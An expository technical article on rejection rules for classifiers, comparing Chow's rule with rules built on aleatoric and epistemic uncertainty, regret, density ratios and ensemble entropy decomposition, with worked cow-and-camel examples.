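# Does separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty give a better rule for rejecting inputs?

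## Ambiguous inputs, novel inputs and the proposal to detect each separately

A classifier is a program that gives an input, such as a photograph, one of a fixed set of labels. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from labelled examples. They output a probability for every label, with the probabilities adding up to one, and predict the label with the largest probability. They make a prediction for every input, even when it is probably wrong. Where errors can do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, engineers can add a rejection rule, which decides whether the system uses each prediction or leaves the case to a person. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, describe the usual construction as a classifier, a score for how far to trust each prediction, and a threshold on that score.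 Most of the field builds on two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, and on Chow's rule, which rejects an input when its largest label probability falls below a threshold.

Chow's rule uses one number, but predictions can go wrong for different reasons. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx et al., 2024) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, and *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström et al., 2025) summarises the causes that the survey places under each. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs in a region where the label itself is in doubt, because the classes overlap or some training labels are wrong. Wrong labels fit a little awkwardly here, since somebody could correct them. Novelty rejection is for inputs in a region with little or no training data, because conditions have changed since training or the input is of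 a rare kind.

*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) illustrates the difference with a classifier that has only two labels, cow and camel, and was trained on photographs of both. The classifier can easily label a clear photograph of a cow. A photograph that shows one of the two animals but is too blurred to tell which is an ambiguous input, because it is a familiar kind of picture with two plausible labels. A photograph of a screwdriver is a novel input, also called out-of-distribution (OOD), because it is unlike the training photographs and neither label is right.

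The label probabilities might be 0.98 for cow on the clear photograph and 0.55 for cow on the blurred one, and Chow's rule would then accept the first and reject the second. The two probabilities must add up to one even for the screwdriver, and nothing else determines them, so the classifier may well output 0.95 for cow. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), the standard introduction to the subject, cites experiments in which trained image classifiers often gave very high probability to wrong answers on particular images.

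### Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

Researchers describe the two difficulties as two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if we knew the true label probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The usual accounts treat a prediction's total uncertainty as the sum of the two.

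Suppose that 60% of photographs blurred in just this way show a cow and 40% show a camel. The best possible guess is "cow", which is wrong 40% of the time however many photographs the classifier has learned from. A classifier that saw few blurred photographs in training might predict "camel" instead and be wrong 60% of the time. That 60% is the sum of 40 points that are aleatoric and 20 that are epistemic, since better training would have removed those 20. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, define the aleatoric part by the errors that a perfect predictor would also make and the epistemic part by the errors that it would avoid.

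This arithmetic works less well for the screwdriver, because there is no true proportion of cows among photographs of screwdrivers. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz add an extra label for "none of the training classes", so accepting the screwdriver is always an error. They also define epistemic uncertainty differently, by how untypical an input is of the training data. The two definitions can give different results. A cow photographed from directly overhead may be very unusual in the training set but still easy to label correctly. Its epistemic uncertainty is then high if measured by rarity but close to zero if measured by avoidable error.

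In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) note that researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty in terms of density, information and variance, and argue that two terms cannot cover all the distinct quantities researchers want to discuss. They propose starting from the decision to be made and the loss caused by a mistake, and deriving the measure of uncertainty from those. That seems sound advice for a rejection rule. The decision is whether to accept a prediction, so the rule should include a quantity if it improves that decision, whatever the quantity is called.

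### Three measures of success

Almost all the evidence on rejection rules uses three measures, which depend on how a score ranks the inputs and not on the size of the score.

The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of another. Suppose an uncertainty score gives two novel photographs the values 0.9 and 0.4 and three familiar ones the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Of the six possible pairs of a novel and a familiar photograph, the novel one has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that separates the groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has one of about 0.5.

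Tests of novelty detection compare novel inputs with familiar ones, while tests of failure detection compare wrong predictions with correct ones. This difference is easy to overlook, and it can reverse the conclusion about whether a score is good. In a novelty test the blurred animal counts as familiar, so ranking it above a screwdriver lowers a score's AUROC, although a sensible rejection rule would reject both photographs. A high AUROC for novelty detection therefore does not establish that a score makes a good rejection rule. A system with a high AUROC for failure detection may still be poor, because, as Traub and colleagues point out, the measure does not account for the classifier's accuracy.

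The risk-coverage curve comes closer to the practical question. Coverage is the share of inputs that the rule accepts, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. When the loss counts only misclassifications, selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) constructs the curve by sorting the inputs from least to most uncertain, accepting them one at a time, and recording the coverage and selective risk after each. For example, if the predictions on five photographs, in that order, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, coverage rises in steps of 20% and the selective risk after each step is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5.

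| Accepted so far | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 0.40 |

The area under the curve is the mean of the last column, about 0.20, and lower is better. An ideal score would put both errors last and reach 0.13, while a random order would average 0.40. Paplhám and colleagues rescale the area so that the ideal order gets 0 and a random order gets 1, which makes scores from different classifiers easier to compare. On that scale, the area for the five photographs is about 0.25.

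Traub and colleagues object to using the area as a summary because an error among the most trusted predictions counts in every later average, and counts heavily in the early ones, which cover few inputs. In the table, the error in third place contributes almost four times as much to the area as the error in last place. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead, which would make the ratio three to one. In a comparison of thirteen scores on six datasets, this change substantially altered the ranking of the scores on five of the datasets, so a narrow win on one measure of area is weak evidence for a rejection rule.

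For the curve to measure both kinds of failure, the test set must include correctly classified, misclassified and novel inputs. If it has no novel inputs, a score that fails to detect them incurs no penalty.

Rank correlation, the third measure, compares two scores. The usual version, Spearman's, replaces each score by its position in the sorted list and gives 1 when the two lists have the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose an aleatoric estimate ranks the three photographs, from low to high, as cow, screwdriver, blurred animal, while an epistemic estimate ranks them as cow, blurred animal, screwdriver. The positions differ by 0 for the cow and by 1 for each of the others. Spearman's formula is 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where S is the sum of the squared differences and n is the number of inputs. Here S is 2 and n is 3, so the correlation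 is 0.5.

Each estimate in this example ranks the right photograph highest, yet the two are positively correlated because both rank the clear cow low. If the aleatoric estimate had ranked the screwdriver below the cow, the correlation would have been −0.5. Three inputs are too few for a serious measurement, but the correlation depends on which inputs are in the pool even when the pool is large, and this dependence underlies a dispute about what high correlations prove.

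### The proposal as four claims

One common way of combining the two kinds of uncertainty is what Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call reject-or-classify. The system rejects an input if its epistemic estimate exceeds a threshold, typically the value that 5% of familiar validation inputs exceed, and otherwise outputs the label probabilities unchanged. This hardly combines the two, because the label probabilities don't affect the decision to reject. If the epistemic estimate is good, the rule rejects the screwdriver but accepts the blurred animal, whose difficulty is aleatoric. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz point out that a bad estimate may lead the rule to reject photographs that are easy to classify and accept novel ones.

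The proposal is to use both estimates to decide whether to reject an input. A rule might reject an input when either estimate exceeds its own threshold, or when a weighted sum of the two exceeds a single threshold. The argument for using both depends on four claims, each of which could be false independently of the others.

1. A good rejection rule needs two quantities, one aleatoric and one epistemic.
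2. Current methods estimate the two quantities separately.
3. Novel inputs raise the epistemic estimate.
4. A rule that uses both estimates rejects better than a rule that uses one score.

The cow-or-camel example does not show that a rejection rule needs two quantities. The blurred animal and the screwdriver should both be rejected, and a single score that ranked both above the clear cow could do this with one threshold. Two quantities may still be needed in practice if every available score misses some inputs: label probabilities may miss the screwdriver, and a novelty score may miss the blurred animal. But a better single score would remove that need. Whether an ideal rule needs both quantities depends on what the rule has to minimise.

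Estimating the two uncertainties separately is called disentanglement, which requires each estimate to respond to its own source of uncertainty and not to the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, explain that novelty detection is supposed to require it because a detector should flag unseen kinds of input without confusing them with familiar inputs that are merely ambiguous. Several methods produce two estimates, most often through the entropy decomposition, which splits the uncertainty of an averaged prediction into two terms, but the estimates do not necessarily carry different information. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) reported that the two interact, and that the aleatoric estimate is unreliable on inputs outside the training distribution. Mucsányi and colleagues then found rank correlations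 of at least 0.78 between the two on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and concluded that no method they tested achieved disentanglement. Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities may themselves be correlated, for instance where a classifier errs mostly on ambiguous inputs.

The expectation that novel inputs raise the epistemic estimate comes largely from Kendall and Gal, who wrote in 2017 that epistemic uncertainty increases for examples outside the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. Bickford Smith and colleagues cite this statement as misleading. If epistemic uncertainty means rarity in the training data, the claim is true by definition, and the only open question is how well a method measures rarity. If it means disagreement among several plausible models, the claim is empirical, and it fails whenever the models all agree on a wrong label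 for a novel input, such as calling the screwdriver a cow. Estimates of rarity can also fail. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that one estimate, which takes little compute and measures novelty from the classifier's largest raw output, often indicates more certainty as inputs move further from the training data.

In a direct comparison, a rule that combines the two estimates can beat a single score even if disentanglement fails, since two entangled estimates may still hold more information together than either does alone. The combined rule can also do badly when the theory is right, if the estimates are too poor to use. A fair test uses the same classifier and mixed pool for every rule and compares the combined rule with the best single score available, rather than with the weaker of its two parts.

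### Rejecting the right inputs and giving the right reason

A system might also use the two estimates to label each rejection as ambiguous or novel. This is a different aim from rejecting the right inputs, and success at one does not imply success at the other. The risk-coverage curve is the same whether a rule rejects the screwdriver as novel or as ambiguous. The label matters to whoever handles the rejected case, because a sharper photograph would help with the blurred animal but not with the screwdriver.

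Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe a rule that marks each rejected input as ambiguous or novel. It uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels instead of one. For each possible label, the method computes the fraction of examples that fit their own labels no better than the new input fits this one. It keeps the label if that fraction exceeds a chosen error level. With two classes, the rule accepts an input if the set holds exactly one label, rejects it as ambiguous if the set holds both, and rejects it as novel if the set is empty.

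Suppose that the fractions for cow and camel are 0.60 and 0.01 on the clear photograph, 0.40 and 0.30 on the blurred one, and 0.02 and 0.01 on the screwdriver. At an error level of 0.05, the rule correctly accepts the cow, rejects the blurred animal as ambiguous and rejects the screwdriver as novel. At 0.35, only the label "cow" remains for the blurred animal, and the rule accepts it. At 0.45, no label remains, and the rule rejects it as novel. Few users would choose levels this high, but they show that whether the rule rejects the same photograph, and for what reason, depends on the error level.

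## What the best rejection rule would use if the true uncertainties were known

The case for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty starts from the claim that a good rejection rule needs a measure of each. We can check this claim without training a network by assuming we know the true label probabilities for every input and working out which rule would then be best.

Chow's rule rejects an input when the expected loss of accepting the prediction exceeds ε, the fixed loss assigned to every rejection. The decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the smaller expected loss for each input also minimises the average loss. Classifiers usually use the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss of accepting a prediction is the probability that it is wrong. Under this loss, Chow's rule rejects an input when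 its largest label probability is below 1 − ε. For the blurred photograph with a 60% chance of showing a cow, accepting the guess "cow" has an expected loss of 0.4, so the rule rejects the photograph if ε is 0.3 and accepts the guess if ε is 0.5.

Rejecting by expected loss and rejecting by the largest label probability can give different decisions when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that calling a camel a cow has a loss of 5 and calling a cow a camel has a loss of 1. A photograph with a 90% chance of showing a cow has an expected loss of 0.5 if the prediction is "cow" and 0.9 if it is "camel", so the lowest expected loss is 0.5. A photograph with a 60% chance of showing a camel has an expected loss of only 0.4 if the prediction is "camel". If rejecting has a loss of 0.45, the best rule rejects the first photograph and accepts the second, even though the first has the clearer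 label. The best rule uses expected loss, and the largest label probability can replace it when all mistakes have the same loss.

Many users can't set a cost for rejecting an input. They may instead set a maximum selective risk and ask for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest selective risk. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow derived the best rule in 1957 both for a fixed cost and for a limit on the share of inputs rejected. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that a fixed cost, a target risk and a target coverage all lead to a threshold on the expected loss, and differ only in where the threshold lies. (If many inputs have exactly the threshold value, the rule may have to accept a random fraction of them.) Any score that ranks the inputs in the same order as their expected loss is therefore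 good enough.

### The expected loss of a learned classifier

A learned classifier does not always choose the best label. Write T for its expected loss at an input, A for the Bayes risk, which is the expected loss of the best possible predictor, and E for the regret, which is the difference between them. Then

T = A + E

by definition. In the earlier example of a classifier that wrongly prefers "camel" for the blurred photograph, T is 0.6, A is 0.4 and E is 0.2.

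The proof in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* also covers a fixed classifier that is not the best possible one. The best rule is again a threshold on expected loss, here the expected loss of that classifier's own predictions, T. An input with A = 0.3 and E = 0 therefore gets the same decision as one with A = 0 and E = 0.3. Both predictions are wrong 30% of the time, so a user who only wants fewer errors among the accepted predictions has no reason to treat them differently. The best rule for this user needs only T, although separating A from E could still help to estimate it.

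A and E depend on the loss. Paplhám and colleagues derive them for three common losses, writing p for the true label probabilities and q for the model's. Two of these losses score the model's probabilities instead of its predicted label. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the true label. The Brier loss is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. The last two columns of the table show the results of the formulas for the paper's example, an input with two possible labels. One label has a true probability of 0.9, but the model gives it 0.55.

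| Loss | Bayes risk A | Regret E | A in the example | E in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 1 minus the largest value in p | largest value in p minus the true probability of the predicted label | 0.10 | 0 |
| Log | entropy of p, −Σ p log p | Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q) | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Brier | 1 − Σ p² | Σ (q − p)² | 0.18 | 0.245 |

The model's confidence on this input is much too low, so its regret is large under the log and Brier losses. Its regret under the 0/1 loss is zero because it still predicts the most probable label. A measure of epistemic uncertainty based on the log loss would count this input as poorly learned, although more training could not reduce the model's error rate there.

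A rule can also go wrong if its measure of total uncertainty is based on a different loss from the task's. Entropy, the Bayes risk under the log loss, is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the labels. Take one input with true label probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another with 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. The entropies are 0.69 and 1.00, so a rule based on entropy rejects the second input first. But the best guess is wrong more often on the first input (50% of the time) than on the second (45%). *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that selective prediction works best when the loss behind the uncertainty measure matches the task loss.

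### Rejecting on regret alone

Franc and Paplhám (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose a rule that ignores the Bayes risk. They penalize an accepted prediction only by the amount its loss exceeds that of the ideal predictor, and they give each rejection a fixed penalty δ. They prove that the best rule under these penalties rejects an input when E exceeds δ.

The proof has two steps. The first fixes the set of accepted inputs and finds the best predictions. The ideal predictor's loss does not depend on what the model predicts, so subtracting it does not change which predictions are best. They are still the ordinary ones that minimise expected loss. The second step fixes the predictions and chooses which inputs to accept. Accepting an input adds E to the expected penalty and rejecting it adds δ, so the best rule accepts the input when E is less than δ and rejects it when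 E is greater.

The ideal predictor is unknown in practice, so Franc and Paplhám define E as an average over all the models that remain plausible after training, weighted by plausibility. Suppose two models are equally plausible, and for one photograph the first gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the prediction is "cow" and T is 0.4. If the first model is right, the ideal predictor predicts "cow" and is wrong 10% of the time. If the second is right, it predicts "camel" and is wrong 30% of the time. The expected Bayes risk is the mean of these, 0.2, so E is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If both models gave "cow" a probability of 0.6 for a second photograph, T would again be 0.4, but all of it would be Bayes risk, so E would be 0. With ε = δ = 0.1, Chow's rule rejects both photographs, while the rule based on regret rejects only the first.

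It may seem odd to accept a prediction that is wrong 40% of the time on the grounds that nobody could do better. The rule makes sense if we ask what a rejection buys. Suppose that, for a fee c, the user can replace the model's answer with the ideal predictor's answer to the same photograph. Keeping the model's answer has an expected loss of A + E. Paying for the ideal answer costs c + A, because the ideal predictor still makes the unavoidable errors. Paying is worthwhile when

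c + A < A + E, which is the same as c < E.

The Bayes risk is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. This is Franc and Paplhám's rule with the fee as the rejection cost. A human expert who sees only the same photograph can't beat the ideal predictor, so E is the most that expert could save. If E is below the fee, sending them the photograph costs more than it can save, however uncertain the label is.

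Chow's rule fits a different kind of rejection, one that costs ε and leads to no further loss, such as a laboratory test that determines the true label. For a photograph with A = 0.4 and E = 0, a test that costs 0.3 is worth buying, but a second opinion at the same price is not. Whether T or E is the better rejection score therefore depends on what happens to the rejected inputs.

Franc and Paplhám tested their rule on simulated data. They drew random cubic curves, added noise whose size varied with the input, and averaged the results over 3,000 trials. This regression problem was simple enough to calculate T and E exactly. Rejecting on E gave the lowest regret among accepted inputs at every size of training set. This confirms the mathematics but is weaker evidence for the rule, since the test scored each rule by regret, which theirs is designed to minimise. The choice between T and E mattered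 least with few training examples, because E then made up most of T and rejecting on either gave almost the same result. As the training set grew, E shrank, and rejecting on T became almost the same as rejecting on noise.

### Limits on both errors and avoidable errors

A user may want to control both quantities. A hospital might accept that some scans are impossible to read reliably, and so allow a fairly high overall error rate, while setting a stricter limit on errors that a better system would have avoided. Paplhám and colleagues work out the best rule for this case. The selective risk is the average of T over the accepted inputs, and the selective regret is the average of E over them. The task is to accept as many inputs as possible while keeping the selective risk at or below a limit r and the selective regret at or below a limit γ. Their theorem states that every optimal rule accepts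 an input when

(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ

for some threshold τ and some weight λ between 1/2 and 1. At λ = 1/2 the score is half of T, which puts the inputs in the same order as T and gives Chow's rule. At λ = 1 it is E, and gives the rule of Franc and Paplhám.

The proof uses a Lagrangian, a standard device that replaces each limit with a price for using it up. It is easiest to begin with limits on the risk and regret summed over the accepted inputs and divided by the number of all inputs, so that the denominator does not change with the rule. Let u be the price of a unit of risk and v the price of a unit of regret, neither of them negative. Accepting an input earns 1, because the aim is to accept as many as possible, and costs uT + vE. Since T = A + E, the net cost of accepting it is

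uA + (u + v)E − 1.

Each input adds its own term to the total, so the best rule accepts exactly those inputs whose term is negative. Dividing the term by 2u + v makes the weights on E and A add up to one, and gives λ = (u + v)/(2u + v) and τ = 1/(2u + v). Regret counts toward both limits and Bayes risk toward only one, so the weight on E can't be smaller than the weight on A, and λ is never below 1/2. A limit that the best rule would meet anyway has a multiplier of zero, so λ is 1/2 when only the risk limit matters (v = 0) and 1 when only the regret limit matters (u = 0).

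The denominator of the selective risk and regret is the number of accepted inputs, which depends on the rule. If the best rule for the original limits accepts a share ρ of all inputs, it also satisfies limits of rρ and γρ on the simpler quantities. Suppose another rule satisfied those limits and accepted a larger share. Its averages over the accepted inputs would be strictly below r and γ, so it would have beaten the best rule under the original limits, which is impossible. The best rule is therefore also best for the simpler limits, and the earlier argument applies to it.

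The theorem assumes that the expected risk and regret are finite and that ties in the score have zero probability. The second assumption fails under the 0/1 loss, because the regret is exactly zero wherever the model picks the best label. As with Chow's rule, the best rule may then have to accept a random fraction of the tied inputs.

Two inputs are enough to show the effect of λ. Input 1 has A = 0.40 and E = 0.02, so it is ambiguous, but the model predicts it almost as well as possible. Input 2 has A = 0.05 and E = 0.30, so it is easy in principle, but the model has not learned it. These values could be log losses.

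| λ | Score of input 1 | Score of input 2 | Rejected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.175 | input 1 |
| 0.56 | 0.187 | 0.190 | input 2, narrowly |
| 0.75 | 0.115 | 0.238 | input 2 |
| 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.300 | input 2 |

The scores are equal when 0.35(1 − λ) = 0.28λ, which gives λ = 5/9, or about 0.56. At that point the weight on E is 1.25 times the weight on A, and regret is weighted a quarter as heavily as risk. So a fairly mild extra concern about avoidable errors is enough to reverse the order of these two inputs.

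For many other pairs, no value of λ would reverse the order. The score can also be written as (1 − λ)T + (2λ − 1)E, where neither weight is ever negative, so an input with both higher T and higher E than another has the higher score at every λ. If T and E put all the inputs in the same order, a single number is enough for every combination of limits, and Paplhám and colleagues found this to be roughly true of most of their datasets. Two quantities are therefore useful when the user limits regret separately and the inputs with the most expected errors are not those with the most avoidable ones.

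### Novel inputs and the ratio of densities

The theory so far has no special place for novelty. When the only aim is to tell novel inputs from familiar ones, the best score is the ratio

g(x) = p_novel(x) / p_familiar(x),

where the two densities describe how common an input like x is among novel inputs and among familiar ones. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics: for any given share of false alarms on familiar inputs, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio catches the most novel ones. Suppose that pictures of tools make up 40% of the novel photographs and 0.1% of the familiar ones, while pictures of cows from directly overhead make up 0.01% of the novel photographs and also 0.1% of the familiar ones. The two kinds are equally rare in the training data, and flagging either one causes the same number of false alarms. But flagging the tools catches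 40% of the novel photographs and flagging the overhead cows catches almost none. The ratios, 400 and 0.1, reflect this, and rarity does not.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example where each input is a single number, x. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the novel density to the familiar density is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x. Among familiar inputs, −3 is much rarer than 2, with a density of 0.004 against 0.054, so a detector based on rarity would flag it first. But the ratio is only 0.0003 at −3, against 7.4 at 2, because novel inputs are even rarer there than familiar ones. Across both distributions, the ratio has an AUROC of 0.92 and rarity has 0.86. Rarity scores 0.86 even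 with a perfect model of the training data, because that model contains no information about where the novel inputs lie.

The density ratio differs from both A and E. It involves no labels, loss or classifier, so two classifiers with very different regrets have the same ideal novelty detector. To compare the ideal scores, Paplhám and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew every quantity exactly. One region had a lot of noise, another had a curve that was hard to learn, and a third had very little training data. They selected the worst 20% of inputs under each score and measured the overlap between two sets as the number of inputs in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.26 between the sets chosen by T and E, at most 0.01 between those chosen by T and the density ratio, and at most 0.35 between those chosen by E and the density ratio.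 They designed the problem to bring out these differences, so the figures don't show how large the differences usually are.

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty disappears as familiar examples accumulate, because the set of plausible models narrows to one, while novel inputs remain as common as before. They demonstrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that modeled uncertainty only in the parameters of its last layer. As they added training data, the classifier got worse at detecting novel inputs, and its performance approached that of a classifier with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

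*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) points out that even with unlimited data, uncertainty about a model's output may persist in regions where training inputs never occur. Whether it does depends on the model. A single linear layer has so few parameters that enough familiar data will fix all of them, and therefore its output everywhere. A more flexible model can fit the familiar data perfectly while its output elsewhere remains unconstrained. The paper also questions whether the remaining uncertainty should count as epistemic, since more data from the same source would not reduce it. A rejection rule may therefore be able to detect novel inputs from disagreement between plausible models, but the definition of epistemic uncertainty does not guarantee this. It depends on how much the model's output can vary outside the training data.

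### Inputs from an unseen class

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) defines novel inputs as those whose true label is outside the set of training labels. The screwdriver is one example. A classifier that can only answer "cow" or "camel" is always wrong about it, so T under the 0/1 loss is 1. The ideal predictor has to choose from the same two labels, so A is also 1 and E is 0. This is an inference from the definitions, and it is the opposite of the usual expectation that a novel input has high epistemic uncertainty. A rule that rejects on the true regret would accept every screwdriver, because paying the fee for the best possible opinion would only buy another wrong answer.

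The result changes if the ideal predictor may also answer "none of the training classes", the extra label that Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz use. It would then be right about the screwdriver, so A would be 0 and E would be 1. T is 1 in both cases, but whether the difficulty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on which answers the ideal predictor may give. The result also depends on the loss. Under the Brier loss, with only the two original labels, the best available answer gives each a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 1.5. A classifier that gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 1.905, so its regret is 0.405 rather than zero. Under the log loss, every answer has an infinite loss, so the regret is undefined.

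The true total would therefore be an excellent score for unseen classes, since no familiar input can have a higher expected 0/1 loss than the screwdriver. It would not clearly separate the screwdriver from the most ambiguous photographs, but, as Xia and Bouganis note, a rejection rule does not need to separate them. The true total is hard to estimate, however. The classifier estimates T as one minus its largest label probability. If it labels the screwdriver a cow with probability 0.95, its estimate is 0.05, while the true value is 1.

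Better label probabilities would not solve this problem. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which every known label is equally likely at every input. If the labels are cow and camel, the exact probability of each is 0.5 for any photograph, given that it shows one of the two animals. But the chance that it shows a tool instead might be 1% for one photograph and 99% for another. A threshold on the largest label probability has to accept both photographs or reject both, although the first is almost certainly familiar and the second almost certainly novel.

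For a mixed pool, Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule that combines the probability of error with the density ratio g(x). Let e(x) be the probability that the best guess is wrong if x is familiar. Let c_in be the penalty for rejecting a familiar input, c_out the penalty for accepting a novel input, and 1 − c_in − c_out the penalty for accepting a misclassified input. The best rule rejects x when (1 − c_in − c_out)e(x) + c_out g(x) > c_in. With c_in = c_out = 0.2, the rule accepts a clear cow with e = 0.02 and g = 0.01, which scores 0.014. It rejects a blurred animal with e = 0.45 and g = 0.1, which scores 0.29, and a screwdriver with e = 0.05 and g = 50, which scores about 10. If c_out is zero, the rule becomes Chow's rule, and if c_in and c_out add up to one, it becomes a threshold on the density ratio alone.

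In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplhám and Průša (2024) derive a rule of the same form from a somewhat different objective and prove it for any fixed classifier, not only the best one. The error term is then the classifier's expected loss on familiar inputs, T. This gives some support to the proposal to use two quantities, but the two are T and the density ratio rather than A and E. Ambiguity and poor training both affect T, while novelty affects the density ratio, which even complete knowledge of A and E on familiar inputs would not determine.

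The density ratio is also much harder to obtain than a label probability, because it depends on novel inputs that the classifier's designers may never have seen. Franc, Paplhám and Průša prove that no algorithm that learns only from familiar examples, however many it has, can be guaranteed to come close to the best rule for every possible pair of distributions. Two deployments can have identical familiar inputs but very different novel ones, and so need different rules. The algorithm gets the same kind of training data in both, which gives it no basis for choosing between those rules. A method that does well without novel examples must therefore rely on an assumption about what novel inputs look like, and can fail if that assumption is wrong. Franc and colleagues avoid the problem by also using unlabelled inputs recorded after deployment, which include some novel ones.

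## Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two numbers

One probability vector cannot show why a classifier is unsure. In the earlier example, the probability of 0.6 for "cow" could be the average of two models that both gave 0.6 or of two that gave 0.9 and 0.3. Researchers usually tell such cases apart with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately.

Engineers build a deep ensemble, the most common kind of ensemble, by training M networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) say in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that M is usually five to ten because training more networks is too expensive. The entropy decomposition takes four steps for each new input.

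1. Run the input through every network and collect the M probability vectors.
2. Average the vectors label by label and compute the entropy of the average, −Σ p log p. This is the total uncertainty.
3. Compute the entropy of each vector separately and average the M results. This is the aleatoric estimate.
4. Subtract the aleatoric estimate from the total. The remainder is the epistemic estimate.

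If two networks give "cow" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.673 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The entropies of the two individual predictions are 0.325 and 0.611, with a mean of 0.468. The epistemic estimate is the entropy of the average minus this mean, or 0.205 nats.

We get the same number by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each network's vector from the average vector, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only when all the members give identical probabilities. In information theory it is called mutual information. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall if we knew the model's parameters. In the example, finding out which of the two networks was right would reduce the uncertainty from 0.673 to 0.468 on average. This split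 is the log-loss version of the earlier one into Bayes risk and regret, except that an average over the members replaces the unknown true probabilities. The quality of that replacement depends on whether the members are a fair sample of the plausible models.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. If engineers leave it on after training, each pass through the network uses a different selection and gives a slightly different output. The passes can then stand in for the members of an ensemble, so only one network needs training, though each prediction still takes many passes. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, used 30 passes per input and got the same results with 10. The vectors form a second-order distribution whatever their source, and some methods train one network to output such a distribution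 directly, usually a Dirichlet distribution.

### Three cases with two labels

Suppose that the labels are cow and camel, and that an ensemble gives one of three patterns of output.

| Members' probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| all (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| half (0.99, 0.01), half (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| all (0.99, 0.01), for a novel input | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

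The first row is what we hope to see for the blurred animal. The second might be a clear photograph of an unusual animal that the networks have not learned, where each network is nearly certain but half predict one label and half the other. The decomposition distinguishes the two cases. But a rule that only has to reject both can use the total alone, since it is 0.693 in each case, the largest possible value with two labels.

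The third row shows the case where every network classifies the screwdriver as a cow. A clear photograph of a cow would produce the same three numbers, so no rule that uses only these numbers can accept the cow and reject the screwdriver.

Measuring disagreement can also miss novel inputs for the opposite reason. In a March 2021 note, Andreas Kirsch asked what would happen if each member of an ensemble individually became better at handling novel inputs. On one common view, the ideal output for such an input gives every label the same probability. If all the members did this for the screwdriver, it would move to the first row, where the total is at its maximum and the epistemic estimate is zero. A rule based on the epistemic estimate would then accept the screwdriver, while a rule based on the total would reject it.

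### Other ways to make the split

Entropy is one of several possible measures. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) and *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) use variance instead and treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. Let θ be one member's probability for the label and μ the average over all members. The law of total variance gives

μ(1 − μ) = mean of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ.

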